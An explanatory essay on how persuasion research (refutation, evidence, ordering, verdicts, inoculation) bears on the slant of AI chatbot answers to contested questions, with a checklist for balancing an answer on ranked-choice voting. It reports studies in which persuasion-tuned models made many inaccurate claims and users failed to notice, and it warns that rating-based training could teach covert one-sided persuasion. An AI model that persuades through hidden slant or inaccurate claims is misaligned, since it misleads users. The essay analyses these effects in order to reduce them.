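The conversion to points assumes a standard deviation of 25, which seems realistic. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on AI persuasion, 1,500 people rated policies on 0–100 sliders before talking to a chatbot, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 25.7.

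The difference between the two averages puts refutational messages about 6.5 points ahead of non-refutational ones. That figure is less certain than the other two because it compares different sets of studies, which may have differed in topic and audience. The 1990 experiment gives some independent evidence that refutational messages do better.

O'Keefe also analysed credibility separately from persuasion, and consumer advertising separately from other messages. Outside advertising, refutational messages did better than one-sided ones on both measures. In advertising, a company that admitted a drawback without rebutting it gained credibility but sold its product about as well as before. Shoppers expect advertisements to leave out drawbacks, so they may give a company more credit for admitting a small one than they would give a politician.

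A message that mentions opposing arguments can be more credible if it also rebuts them. *The impact of refutation on credibility* reports this effect in an experiment with 853 teenagers and eight messages against binge drinking and marijuana. The effect depended on how ambivalent the issue was and whether the arguments were emotional or rational.

### Why a reliable average predicts a single answer poorly

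O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, asked a different question about this evidence: how far could a writer rely on it when writing the next message? They collected 30 meta-analyses, each about one choice a persuader has to make, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. They included only experiments that compared two versions of a message, and required at least ten studies for each choice. They reanalysed every set with a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies, and calculated a prediction interval alongside each average.

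The sidedness analysis used O'Keefe's 1999 data from 107 studies and 20,111 people. The average r was −0.002, about a tenth of a point on the 0–100 scale. The 95% prediction interval ran from −0.277 to 0.273, about 14 points either way.

It would be easy to conclude from that average that rebuttal makes no difference. But the 107 studies are the 42 refutational and 65 non-refutational ones added together, and their effects cancel out:

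(42 × 0.08 − 65 × 0.05) / 107 ≈ 0.001.

This simple version doesn't account for the sizes of the studies, but its result is within a rounding error or two of the published figure. The average combines two formats, but a writer would use one or the other.

The wide interval is harder to explain away. Some of the width must come from mixing the formats, and a rough calculation shows how much. If 39% of the studies have an average of 0.08 and 61% have an average of −0.05, the difference between the formats contributes a variance of 0.39 × 0.61 × 0.13², or about 0.004. An interval of 0.275 either way implies a total variance of about (0.275/1.98)², or 0.019. So whether the message rebuts the objections accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. If we remove that fifth and assume that the rest is the same for both formats, we get these approximate ranges for the next study:

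| Format, compared with a one-sided message | Average | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Refutational | 4 points more persuasive | 8 points less to 17 points more |
| Non-refutational | 2.5 points less persuasive | 15 points less to 10 points more |

On these assumptions, a message that rebuts the opposing arguments would do worse than a one-sided message in about a quarter of settings, and a message that mentions them without rebutting them would do better than a one-sided message in about a third.

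The effect of a rebuttal presumably depends on whether readers had already thought of the objection, how good the reply is and how much they care about the topic. The effect in any one answer may therefore differ from the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken had little success finding out which conditions matter. They looked at 93 average effects, each for a particular kind of message or audience, across various design choices, and 90 of the prediction intervals included effects in both directions. With two conditions specified at once, 211 out of 214 did. They acknowledge that subtler conditions might predict the direction better, since meta-analysts can only test conditions that the original researchers recorded.

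They advise persuaders to choose the approach more likely to work, but not to expect much from it. Its chances may be a little worse than they look, because studies that found no difference may never have been published.

Because the average effects are small, a developer also needs a large sample to test the choice. An experiment needs about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an r of 0.10, and the median study in the collection had 161. By the same formula, detecting O'Keefe's 0.08 takes about 1,220 people, or about 440 if each person also gives an earlier rating that correlates with the final one at 0.8. If a company tested two versions on 100 users and saw no difference, that would be very weak evidence that the versions have the same effect.

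### Two explanations for the pattern

According to the discounting hypothesis, people give less weight to a speaker's arguments when they suspect the speaker wants to persuade them. If the speaker brings up the other side, they are less suspicious and discount the arguments less. In the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, the quality of a message's arguments matters more when people are able and motivated to think about it. When they aren't, they rely more on shortcuts such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert.

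In a meta-analysis, Allen used the elaboration model to predict that the better format would depend on whether the audience already agreed, the pattern Hovland and colleagues had reported. The pooled studies didn't support this prediction, and Allen considered the results more consistent with discounting.

Discounting alone, though, explains only why refutational messages are more persuasive than one-sided ones. If mentioning the other side makes a speaker seem fairer, non-refutational messages should also be more persuasive than one-sided ones, but on average they are less so. O'Keefe's explanation is that an advocate who states an objection without answering it gives people a reason to disagree.

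The two ideas fit together in a simple formula:

effect = c × S − O.

Here S is how far the supporting arguments would move someone who took them at face value, c is the fraction that survives discounting, and O is the pull of any objections left standing. Suppose that S is 14 points. These invented values for the rest come close to O'Keefe's averages:

| Format | c | O | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
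| One-sided | 0.5 | 0 | 7.0 points |
| Refutational | 0.8 | 0 | 11.2 points |
| Non-refutational | 0.6 | 4 | 4.4 points |

The formula is also consistent with the advertising result, in which admitting a minor flaw made the company more credible but no more persuasive. If the admission raises c from 0.5 to 0.7 and the flaw subtracts 2.8 points, the effect is 0.7 × 14 − 2.8 = 7 points, the same as for the one-sided advertisement (0.5 × 14).

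A formula with this many adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so the fit is not evidence that it is right. The formula also leaves out another reason why rebuttals might work. Many readers already know the main objection, and a good reply weakens it, which a one-sided message does not do. This explanation doesn't depend on readers being suspicious of the speaker, and it would make the quality of the reply very important. It fits the central claim of the elaboration model, which has better support than the prediction that failed. O'Keefe describes many experiments in which the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones grew as people scrutinised the message more closely. A reader who is skimming might not notice that a rebuttal is weak, but one who is paying attention might be annoyed by it.

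### Carrying the results over to AI answers

To apply the older research to AI answers, we need four premises.

1. On average, a message that rebuts objections moves people further toward its view than one that omits them, and a message that leaves them unrebutted moves people less far. The meta-analyses support this directly.
2. The rebuttal causes the difference. The consistency across 17 messages supports this too, but a message with rebuttals is also longer and contains more information, so it isn't certain.
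3. People respond to an AI answer much as they respond to a leaflet or a speech. This is an inference.
4. An answer that rebuts only one side works as advocacy even if it never recommends anything. This is also an inference. The effect is probably weaker than with an open advocate, because messages that state their conclusion are on average slightly more persuasive.

If all four hold, a chatbot's most persuasive format is a refutational answer that looks balanced. An answer that presents the opposing arguments without rebutting them moves readers less toward either side. Given the credibility results, the readers whom a refutational answer persuades most may also find it the most credible, which makes it hard to detect. A developer who relied on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally train a model to write this way.

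The third premise is the shakiest, because discounting depends on suspicion, and someone who asks a chatbot a question may not suspect it of trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that people were less persuaded when the researchers disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent, which suggests that they hadn't fully allowed for that intent without being told. Suppose c starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5. A one-sided answer then has an effect of 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 points. Rebutting the objections can add at most 1.4 points, because c can't go above 1, while leaving them unrebutted lowers the effect by 4 points if c stays the same. On this account, rebuttals add less with a trusted chatbot than they did for human advocates, and unrebutted objections take away more. If rebuttals instead work mainly by answering doubts that readers already have, the gain should persist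 however much people trust the source. An experiment that varied both the disclosure and the rebuttal could distinguish between these accounts.

A chatbot can also respond to a particular reader's objections, whereas the older messages gave everyone the same replies, whether or not they had those objections in mind. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs, people first gave their reasons for a belief. Some then had a three-round conversation with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and others read a single message that the model had tailored to those reasons. If rebuttals work because they answer the reader's own objection, O'Keefe's 4 points may be an underestimate for a chatbot that has been told the objection.

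The choice of outcome measure could also matter. O'Keefe and Hoeken treated attitudes, intentions and behaviour as interchangeable because earlier work had found similar average differences between formats across all three. That may not hold for AI conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour. In one of its experiments, how much people said they had learned was closely related to attitude change (r = 0.85) but not to behavioural change (r = −0.16). Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to act. A rebuttal is mostly information, so it might change what users think about ranked-choice voting without affecting whether they sign a petition for it.

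In *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*, Ou, Ho and Wijaya (2025) had a chatbot correct misinformation about cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells. They varied whether the correction was one-sided or two-sided and whether the chatbot showed strong or weak signs of expertise. Participants found two-sided corrections more credible when the chatbot seemed expert. Differences in credibility statistically accounted for the joint effect of expertise and sidedness on participants' attitudes to cultivated meat and their intentions to eat it.

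This is some evidence that the format's effect depends on what people think of the chatbot, as the discounting hypothesis predicts. It doesn't settle which format to use, because the credibility result compares two chatbots that both gave two-sided corrections. The researchers also didn't randomise credibility, so it may not have caused the changes in attitude. And a correction argues for one side from the start, unlike an even list of arguments that advocates neither. There is no average effect for such lists in either the old or the new sidedness studies.

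### Rebutting one side, every side or none

When a user asks whether the city should adopt ranked-choice voting, the model can reply to only the critics, to both sides or to neither. An answer that replies to both might read: "Supporters say the winner needs a majority, though this means a majority of the ballots still in the count. Opponents say the ballot takes longer to fill in, though most people who have used it tell pollsters they found it easy."

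Suppose each side's arguments would move a typical reader 6 points, and a good reply halves that effect. These numbers are again invented, and they don't include any change in credibility.

| Which arguments get a reply | Pull of supporters' case | Pull of opponents' case | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Opponents' only | 6 | 3 | 3 points toward adoption |
| Both sides', equally good replies | 3 | 3 | 0 |
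| Both sides', better replies to opponents | 4 | 2 | 2 points toward adoption |

Rebutting only one side's arguments changes users' beliefs the most, which is sometimes the right outcome, such as when only the critics have made a factual mistake. Someone who holds a conspiracy belief is also better served by a reply to their reasons than by a respectful list of perspectives. The decision to rebut one side has to rest on the evidence for the particular claim rather than on how many rebuttals the model generates for each side, since that number may only reflect which rebuttals were more common in its training data.

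Replying to every side shows readers how well each argument holds up, which a bare list does not, and may better prepare them to hear the arguments again. It also seems like the fairest option, but a likely result in practice is the last row of the table, where both sides get a reply and the replies to the opponents are better. A grader who counts replies will pass that answer. The answer is also longer, and readers who see every argument rebutted may conclude that nobody has a good case. That impression could be false if one argument was strong and the model gave it a weak reply for the sake of symmetry.

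Rebutting neither side is safest when the disagreement is about values. A model can't use facts to rebut someone who cares more about a simple ballot than about a wider choice of candidates. If it tries, it is just arguing for the other value. Readers also seem to accept answers without rebuttals. On 85% of the issues that Stray and colleagues tested, any answer that one side approved of more than the balanced one got less approval from the other side. This result concerns approval, so it doesn't show that the answers left opinions unchanged. On a factual question, listing arguments without replying to them risks false balance.

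Here too, it helps to separate facts from values, so that the model can correct factual errors on either side and leave value judgments without a reply. To check a draft, a developer can list the arguments on each side, mark the ones that get a reply, and see whether any of the rest has an equally good one. The refutational answer about ranked-choice voting omits a good reply to at least one of the supporters' points, which is that the "majority" leaves out everyone whose ballot has dropped out of the count. The developer can either add that reply or remove the others.

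## Deciding the order, the amount of evidence and the verdict

Two answers can list the same two positions, rebut neither, and still shift readers' views in different directions. Here are two invented drafts of an answer about ranked-choice voting, each cut down to one argument per side.

- Draft A: "Supporters say that voters can back a minor candidate more safely. If that candidate finishes last, the ballot moves to the voter's next choice, and the county elections office counted 9,000 such transfers in the neighbouring city's last election. Opponents say that the ballot takes longer to fill in."
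- Draft B: "Supporters say that voters can back a minor candidate more safely. Opponents say that the ballot takes longer to fill in. Voters have to compare several candidates instead of picking one, and the county elections office found that this took people in the neighbouring city 50 seconds longer on average."

Each draft explains one side's argument and supports it with a figure from a named source, but states the other side's position without explanation or evidence. Anyone who checked only which views appear and which get a rebuttal would score the two drafts the same.

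### The amount of evidence

Of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, only two had a prediction interval that excluded zero. One is a sales technique in which the seller confuses people with an odd phrase, such as a price in pennies, and then restates the offer. The other is the amount of evidence. Across 31 studies with 4,697 participants, messages with more evidence were more persuasive, with an average r of 0.225, or about 11.5 points on the 0–100 scale. The prediction interval ran from 0.040 to 0.395, or about 2 to 21.5 points. Adding evidence is therefore much more reliable than adding a rebuttal.

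The data come from reviews published in 1985 and 1986, so the studies are older than the web.

They also compared separate messages, with one group reading a well-supported case and another a thinly supported one, so applying the result to two sides within one answer is an inference. Suppose each side's argument moves readers as far as it would alone, and the opposing effects subtract. Strengthening only the supporters' evidence would then move readers 11.5 points toward the reform, and strengthening only the opponents' would move them 11.5 points away, so the two answers would leave readers 23 points apart. That is surely too much for drafts as short as A and B, where "more evidence" means one figure. The effect could also be smaller because nobody in the answer is advocating anything, or larger because a bare assertion looks weaker next to a well-supported one. An experiment that varied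 the evidence for each side independently would settle the question.

Unequal evidence is a likely source of hidden slant because it can arise without anyone intending it, and every sentence in the resulting answer can still be true. A model's training data may include more studies on one side, or one side's concerns may be easier to measure. For example, officials can measure how long people take to vote more easily than how fair a voting system is.

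Giving each side the same amount of evidence isn't always the remedy for an uneven answer, since it would create false balance on a settled question. The remedy depends on whether the evidence is uneven in the research or only in the answer. If it is uneven in the research, a weight-of-evidence statement can make that explicit.

### Reasons, sources and conclusions

The same review covers three other ways of making a case more explicit. The points again assume a standard deviation of 25.

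| What the message adds | Studies | Average r | Points | Likely range in the next study (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fully spelled-out argument | 18 | 0.14 | 7 | −6 to 20 |
| A stated conclusion | 17 | 0.10 | 5 | −9 to 20 |
| Named sources | 13 | 0.07 | 4 | −6 to 13 |

In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe describes a study in which some advertisements stated why the evidence supported the claim and others left readers to work it out. In a 1955 study, two speeches contained the same evidence, but only one named each person or document quoted and gave the place and date. O'Keefe points out that the sources in studies that tested naming sources were mostly good, so naming a poor source may not help.

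On average, stating an argument fully makes it more persuasive, even if it also gives people more to object to. However, all three ranges include zero. In practice the three additions tend to come together, because the side that gets a study usually also gets the name of whoever ran it and an explanation of why it matters. These reviews measured each addition separately, and the points in the table probably overlap, so they shouldn't be added up.

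### How AI models persuade with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments on what makes an AI model persuasive, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

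A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, the most of the eight instructions. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, moved people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

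The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive (average r = 0.76), and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement. The correlation is imprecise (interval 0.05 to 0.99) because each comparison involved only eight strategies. The researchers randomised the strategies but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have contributed.

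More facts also meant more errors. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 62% under the information strategy and 78% under the others. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Anyone who tries to even up a lopsided answer by asking the model for more facts on the weaker side may therefore get some that are wrong.

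A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that AI models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, even after the debaters had practised against the AI. The researchers then limited a model to replies of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the replies were also shorter and slower, the fall can't be put down to fewer claims alone. The debaters matched the restricted model with only about four or five claims per conversation.

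Users in these experiments were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with users' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Most of the persuasion wore off among people who answered again five to ten months later, with the AI's effect dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These results allow a rough guess at the effect of a short answer that gives one side three claims and the other side one. At 0.3 points per claim, the two extra claims would add 0.6 points. But in 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, and on that scale tripling the number has the same effect wherever it starts. Going from 12 claims to 37 roughly triples the number and added 4.2 points, so going from one to three would add about 4 as well. Both figures extrapolate from long conversations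 with a model that was trying to persuade, and a single text persuades less than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word persuasive message moved readers 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model, and a conversation moved them about 3 points more. For Drafts A and B, a few points at most seems a better guess than the 11.5 from the older studies.

### Where more information did not help

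*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information instruction on newer models. Its two experiments involved 19,145 people and two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the second experiment, from November 2025, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. The figures below are increases over a placebo in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale.

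| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information instruction had no advantage across the models as a whole. The drop for OpenAI's model is the most convincing part of the pattern, because its predecessor GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the first experiment (12.7 compared with 17.1). Claude and Grok gained less than one percentage point in that experiment, well within the margin of error.

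Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation by having an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten features. The prominence of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's views moved. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest positive relation, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. The information instruction may therefore have replaced a more persuasive approach. These are correlations, and a chatbot may well argue differently with someone who is already being persuaded. This finding and the earlier one can also both be true, because the ratings measured how prominent sources and numbers were, whereas the earlier work counted claims.

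Developers therefore have to test an instruction such as "give more evidence" on the model they are using. The ratings also suggest comparing how much an answer hedges each side, because conversations in which the chatbot hedged and admitted trade-offs were less persuasive. If an answer reports what supporters "have shown" but what opponents "suggest may be true", the wording alone could favour the supporters. This is also an inference, since none of these experiments compared hedges within one answer.

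### Which view comes first

Primacy is the advantage that the first items in a list have in people's memory and judgment, and recency is the advantage of the last items. Much of the evidence on these effects in political information comes from search engine experiments. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, according to the abstract quoted in Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections*.

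In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, half favouring David Cameron and half favouring Ed Miliband. One group saw Cameron's pages first, another saw Miliband's first, and a third saw them alternate. Rankings that favoured a candidate increased that candidate's votes by 39.0%. A warning about the bias cut the increase to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results eliminated the increase, but that is nearly true by definition because an alternating list favours neither candidate.

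These percentages make the shifts sound larger than they are. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on topics other than elections, with people who said they had no strong opinion. They reported a 25% shift on whether AI is useful or dangerous. Of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, 124 held the favoured view beforehand and 155 held it afterwards. Their share of the group rose from 50% to 63%, or 13 percentage points, which is still a lot for reordering a list.

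Order can have this effect in two ways. People may give more weight to what they read first, or they may stop reading before they reach the other side. Searchers mostly stop early. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2017 count in which the top three results received 62% of clicks. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by showing people a single page of ten results, with equal numbers for and against, in orders with three levels of bias. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward whichever view was in the majority among the results they examined. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) offers similar evidence, because a biased order predicted changes of opinion only among people who had clicked on at least one result.

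The study closest to testing an AI answer is *Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles* (Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda, May 2026). Everyone read the same five GPT-4 articles, ranging from strongly for gun freedom to strongly for gun control, in one of seven orders. No order produced a detectable change in people's position on guns or their feelings about either side. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the analysis included only 90 people and one group had a single member. Even a comparison of the two largest groups, with 29 and 23 people, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

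Some results hint at primacy. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), most attitude change came during the first of several searches. The researchers suggested that this could be due to primacy or to participants thinking they were supposed to change their minds. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), which paired search pages with AI-generated podcasts, found that attitudes changed along different paths for different sequences, but the main effects of viewpoint bias were not statistically significant.

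If order matters mainly because people stop reading, it should matter little in a three-sentence answer and more in a ten-paragraph one. A long answer can cover one topic at a time and give both sides of each, so that a reader who stops halfway has still read both sides of the topics covered so far. A developer can also have the model put each side first half the time. This evens out any order effect across users, but the order can still affect someone who reads only one answer.

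### Whether to end with a verdict

Stating a conclusion makes a message about 5 points more persuasive on average, and O'Keefe found no sign that this effect depended on the audience's education or on whether they already agreed. The messages in those studies each argued for one view. A verdict might have a larger effect at the end of a balanced list, because the list alone doesn't favor any view.

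Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, studied the short answers that search engines show in a box above the results. On debated topics such as school uniforms, people tended to adopt whichever stance appeared in the box and to use its reasoning when they explained their own view.

The case for leaving the judgment to the reader is based on results like these. One company's model may answer the same question for millions of people, and a verdict would push them all toward the same view. On a question of values, the model has no expertise that would justify that influence. Some readers will also accept the verdict without reading the reasons.

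The case for openness starts with ethics. O'Keefe draws on pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument in which being evasive about one's claims is a fault. He also points out that advocates who avoid this fault tend to persuade better, but that is no reason for openness in a chatbot that isn't supposed to persuade. The stronger reason is that an answer can favour one side without giving a verdict. Draft A has no conclusion, yet it favours the reform, and saying so in a closing sentence would at least show readers what to discount.

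Leaving out the verdict is therefore a good policy only when the rest of the answer is balanced, because otherwise it hides the slant. Where the evidence supports a conclusion about a fact, the answer should state it, because a reader who has to infer it may get it wrong. Where the choice depends on values, a conditional verdict keeps most of the benefits of both giving a verdict and leaving it out, because it tells readers which option follows from each priority and lets them choose the priority. If a user directly asks what the model would choose, the answer can give a choice and the value judgment behind it.

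### A checklist for the ranked-choice answer

These steps turn Draft A into an answer that gives both arguments the same treatment.

1. Count the checkable claims on each side. Draft A has three for supporters (voting for a minor candidate is safer, ballots move to the next choice, 9,000 did so) and one for opponents.
2. Find out whether the gap exists in the evidence. The elections office also timed voters, as Draft B mentions, so the fault lies with the draft. If nobody had timed them, the answer should say so.
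3. Verify every figure and delete any that fail. Don't add weak claims just to make the numbers match.
4. Compare the wording. If one side gets a named source, an explanation or a confident verb, the other should get one too wherever the evidence allows it.
5. Check the order. With one argument per side, either can go first. If the answer grows, take one topic at a time.
6. Decide on the verdict. This choice depends on how much people value a wider choice of candidates compared with a quick ballot, so a conditional verdict fits.

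The result might read: "Ranked-choice voting makes it safer to back a minor candidate, because the ballot moves to the voter's next choice if that candidate finishes last. The county elections office counted 9,000 such transfers in the neighbouring city's last election. The ballot also takes longer to fill in, because voters have to compare several candidates instead of picking one. The same office found that voters took 50 seconds longer on average. These points favour the change if a wider choice matters more to you, and the present system if a quick, simple ballot matters more."

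## Predicting how readers will meet later arguments

An answer can keep affecting readers after they close the chat. Someone who asks a chatbot about ranked-choice voting in spring may get a leaflet from its opponents in autumn, and the way the chatbot presented the opponents' case could change how she reacts to the leaflet. Most persuasion experiments would miss this, because they measure opinion straight after a single message. Inoculation theory, which dates from the early 1960s, deals with how an earlier message affects people's response to a later one.

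### Why a weakened argument can protect a belief

The American psychologist William McGuire modeled his idea of inoculation against persuasion on vaccination. A vaccine contains a weakened dose of a virus, which prompts the body to make antibodies without making the person ill. McGuire thought that a weak argument against a belief, together with a rebuttal, could similarly prepare someone for a stronger argument.

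1. Threat: the person realises that somebody may attack the belief, which gives them a reason to prepare.
2. A weakened argument: they see a version of the attack that makes them think but is too feeble to change their mind.
3. A rebuttal: they read a reply, which they can reuse later or imitate when they have to invent replies of their own.

McGuire first tested the idea on "cultural truisms", widely shared beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He chose them because people who have never heard a belief challenged have had no practice at defending it and no reason to practise, just as a person raised in a germ-free room may be healthy but has no resistance to disease. Truisms also made the experiments better controlled, since participants started with similar opinions and few ready-made replies.

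In a 1961 experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, students rated their agreement with such truisms on a 15-point scale. Average agreement was about 12.6 among students who read no attack and 6.6 among those who read an attack without preparation. Reading extra arguments for the truism before the attack raised the average only to 7.4, while reading weakened counterarguments with rebuttals raised it to 10.3, preventing about three fifths of the drop. In a companion experiment, the rebuttals also protected students against attacks that used different arguments, so the students must have gained something more general than specific replies.

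Later researchers moved from truisms to contested topics, which are closer to ranked-choice voting and most other questions on which a chatbot gives several views. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), by the communication researchers John Banas and Stephen Rains, combined 54 cases. After an attack, inoculated people held on to their original position better than untreated people (d = 0.43, or about 11 points on the 0–100 scale) and better than people who had read only supportive arguments (d = 0.22, or about 5.5 points). Inoculation again protected people against arguments that the treatment hadn't rebutted, and this protection didn't differ significantly from protection against the rebutted ones.

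Two of McGuire's ideas had less support. Greater threat did not significantly increase resistance, even though threat was supposed to motivate the whole process. McGuire also expected resistance to grow for a while as people thought of more replies, but the average effects were about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and smaller after about two weeks. Studies with long delays may have differed in other ways too, so two weeks is a rough guide to how long the protection lasts.

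### Better judgment or more distrust

Resistance to a later argument is useful if the argument is bad and harmful if the argument is good. This distinction became important when psychologists began using inoculation against misinformation, often calling it "prebunking". *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* points out that people also use that term for warnings and labels that lack the main components of inoculation.

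The best-known example is Bad News, a free online game of about 15 minutes in which the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gather followers without losing credibility. Players learn six techniques, such as impersonating people and using emotional language. Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game, covers three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19. Both games try to inoculate people against techniques instead of particular claims, so that one treatment works against many falsehoods.

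After playing, people usually rate false headlines as less reliable. They could have become better at telling true headlines from false ones, or more suspicious of all headlines. Signal detection theory separates these two changes by distinguishing discrimination, which is how well someone can tell true items from false ones, from response bias, which is their general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the item.

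Suppose people judge 100 true and 100 false headlines, with these invented results:

| | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 70 | 30 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After training that improves judgment | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| After training that breeds suspicion | 58 | 20 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

Both kinds of training raise the number of false headlines that people catch from 70 to 80. But the suspicious group also rejects 42 true headlines instead of 30, and is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. A researcher who tested only false headlines would miss this and call both kinds of training equally successful.

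The last two columns come from converting each percentage to a z-score, its position on a normal curve in standard deviations. If H is the proportion of true headlines called true and F is the proportion of false headlines called true, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

Before training, z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.30) = −0.52, which gives d′ ≈ 1.05 and c = 0. A positive c means people lean toward answering "false".

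Many studies use a simpler measure, the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones, and call it discernment. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, showed that this measure depends on how strict people are as well as on how well they discriminate. For example, a very trusting group might rate 95% of true headlines and 72% of false ones as true, a difference of 23 points. If the group only became more suspicious and those rates fell to 70% and 30%, the difference would rise to 40 points and the group would seem much more discerning, even though its d′ is about 1.05 both times.

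### The dispute over the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five earlier papers on the games Bad News and Go Viral!. They measured discrimination by the area under a curve that plots the share of true items rated above a cut-off (H) against the share of false items rated above it (F), for every cut-off on the rating scale. This area amounts to the chance that someone rates a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

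In one experiment, 96 people played Bad News. Their discrimination score went from 0.73 to 0.75, a change that could easily be due to chance, but they became clearly more inclined to answer "false" (d = 0.47). A control group of 102 people showed no significant change on either measure. Most of the other data showed the same pattern, and the exceptions are harder to interpret. Among 13,564 people who took a survey inside the game, discrimination rose from 0.88 to 0.91 (d = 0.17), but the shift toward distrust was larger (d = 0.40). That survey had no control group and used only five headlines. In an experiment on Go Viral!, players' discrimination rose from 0.86 to 0.89, but the control group's also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86.

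*Re-examining the bad news game* later reported no evidence of better discrimination between true and false Indian headlines. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes another independent experiment, published by Hoes and colleagues in 2024, which also found more scepticism without better discrimination.

A meta-analysis of 42 studies with 42,530 people seemed to show the opposite (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*). Inoculated people found misinformation less credible (d = −0.36) and accurate information more credible (d = 0.20). General distrust can't explain this, since it would have lowered the credibility of both.

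In *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) checked the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues against the original studies. At least 11 studies in the result for misinformation and at least 11 in the result for accurate information didn't belong there, mostly because they had measured something else. Those studies carried 36% and 41% of the weight in the two results. Loughnan and colleagues also found data from the wrong experimental groups and implausible sample sizes. Lu and colleagues responded with a correction that clarified their methods, and the corrected paper still reports the effects above. With so much of the weight in question, the rise in belief in accurate information is weak evidence against the distrust explanation. A larger review, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions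 on Misinformation*, covered 85,373 people but measured only their responses to misleading content, so it can't distinguish judgment from suspicion.

The strongest reply came from some of inoculation's leading proponents. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people, using the kind of method the critics had asked for. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and people did not become more inclined to call everything false. The reanalysis used much more data than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had, and it moved Stafford, an outside observer, back toward thinking that inoculation works.

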